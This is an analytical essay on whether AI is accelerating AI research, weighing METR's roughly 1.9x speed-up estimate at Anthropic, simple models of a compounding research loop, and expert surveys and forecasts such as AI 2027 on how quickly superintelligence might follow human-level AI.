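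Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings in November and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. METR's estimate of 1.9 nearly meets the threshold if it means that progress is twice as fast as before, for whatever reason. If AI by itself must have doubled the pace, the relevant estimate is about 1.6, which falls short. But the same calculation with METR's upper figure of 2.8 gives about 2.1, so the data don't rule out a doubling due to AI alone.

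McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it's hard to know exactly how much. METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. But its interviews found what it calls "signs of life", which it takes to mean that this could change soon.

### A faster pace or a rising one

The pace might double once and then stay there, so a doubling alone is not an intelligence explosion. One year of data is not enough to show whether the pace will keep rising.

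Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that AI has doubled the pace by the time developers have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Let $p$ be the pace as a multiple of the old one. If each further year's worth of progress adds the same amount to the pace as before, then $dp/dt = p/2$. If each one multiplies the pace by the same factor as before, then $dp/dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot p^2$. These rules fit the past equally well but lead to very different futures:

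| Effect of each further year's worth of progress | Time until the pace is ten times the old one |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Adds half the old pace | 3.2 years |
| Multiplies the pace by 1.41 | 1.2 years |

In the last case, the pace would become infinite after about 1.4 years, which won't happen. But a limit on training time or chips might stop the acceleration at either three times or three hundred times the old pace.

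METR looked for such limits in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no convincing evidence of any that would take effect within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit. Anthropic kept buying chips throughout, so nobody has measured what the loop would do on a fixed number of them, which is what $r$, the returns to research, describes.

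Anthropic has a separate argument that the loop will continue. It points out that sudden insights in AI research arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work. So Anthropic thinks that, on a conservative reading of the evidence, the gains will compound even if Claude never learns to choose the right problems.

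The first part of this is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and people keep doing it at the same speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to twentyfold. That would be an enormous change, but the gains would stop compounding unless AI took over the last 5% or helped people do it faster.

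Anthropic also considers this possible, noting that AI systems have often failed for a long time at tasks, such as explaining jokes, before becoming good at them. It describes three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep setting directions, or AI builds its successors by itself. It thinks the second is the most likely direction for now. It considers the first unlikely because none of its measures has started to level off yet. This is only modest evidence against a stall, since the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one.

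### How long from human level to superintelligence?

People have made many forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but far fewer of how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Two surveys of AI researchers included a direct question about this.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first of these surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion*. They asked respondents to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

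AI Impacts asked a similar question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 738 researchers answered at least in part. It asked how soon after "high-level machine intelligence" machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher bar than human-level AI as Legg or Genewein and colleagues define it.

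| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, highly cited researchers only | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

So the typical researcher thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow human-level AI within two years, but at least as likely as not to follow within thirty. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and by that standard these researchers mildly supported claim C, that human-level AI will quickly become superintelligent. They mostly rejected the claim if "quickly" means within weeks or months.

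In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher also gave a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Respondents thought this more likely than machines becoming vastly better than people at all professions, perhaps because many machines that were merely good could speed up progress.

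These surveys are dated because most respondents had not yet used a modern language model. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The answers depend a lot on the wording, too. In AI Impacts' next survey, in 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The first should bring the second fairly close, at least technically, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Their forecasts for the two-year and thirty-year periods may be just as unsettled.

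The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives a much shorter interval. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander helped write, an AI that can do the work of the best programmers, faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. Within about a year, it is followed by an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research, then one that far surpasses them, and then superintelligence. The group estimates that the programming AI would speed up progress in algorithms about fivefold compared with people working alone, and that the speed-up would be in the thousands by the time superintelligence arrives.

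*AI 2027* and the surveys use different starting points, and accounting for this makes the difference between their forecasts larger. The AI Futures Project starts counting at a superhuman programmer, which might be very bad at plumbing or comforting a patient, while AI Impacts starts only when machines can do everything. Someone who believed *AI 2027* would expect superintelligence before or soon after machines could do every job, so they should answer the two-year question with something close to 100%. The median answer was 10%. These forecasters therefore disagree about the facts, mainly about how quickly AI that can do AI research would improve itself.

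Legg's forecast is harder to compare. His interval of three to six years runs from minimal AGI to full AGI, which need only match human ability, so it ends before superintelligence begins. Its starting point is different too. An AI could do everything a typical person can do and still be a poor AI researcher, or be a brilliant programmer and still fail at something any adult can do. If brilliant programming comes first, the fast part of the AI Futures Project's forecast might be over before Legg's interval starts. Full AGI could then follow minimal AGI sooner than he expects, even if he is right about what minimal AGI requires.

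The new measurements have moved some people towards shorter forecasts. Thezvi writes that METR's doubling puts the world several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully design its own successor less than a year away. This comparison probably overstates the case for shorter forecasts. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Algorithms are only part of overall progress, and by the rough calculation above, AI has made algorithmic progress at Anthropic about 2.1 times as fast, which would be on schedule but not clearly ahead.

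OpenAI's own target is slower than the extrapolation. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after the intern, and even that system would work under human supervision. A much stronger loop could begin once OpenAI reaches this target, but we still wouldn't know how long the loop would take to produce a superintelligence.

Forecasters who follow AI research closely have recently underestimated how fast it would move. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is higher, even after removing the part of the acceleration that AI probably didn't cause. If METR's figure for all developers is the right one, however, the same calculation gives 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.
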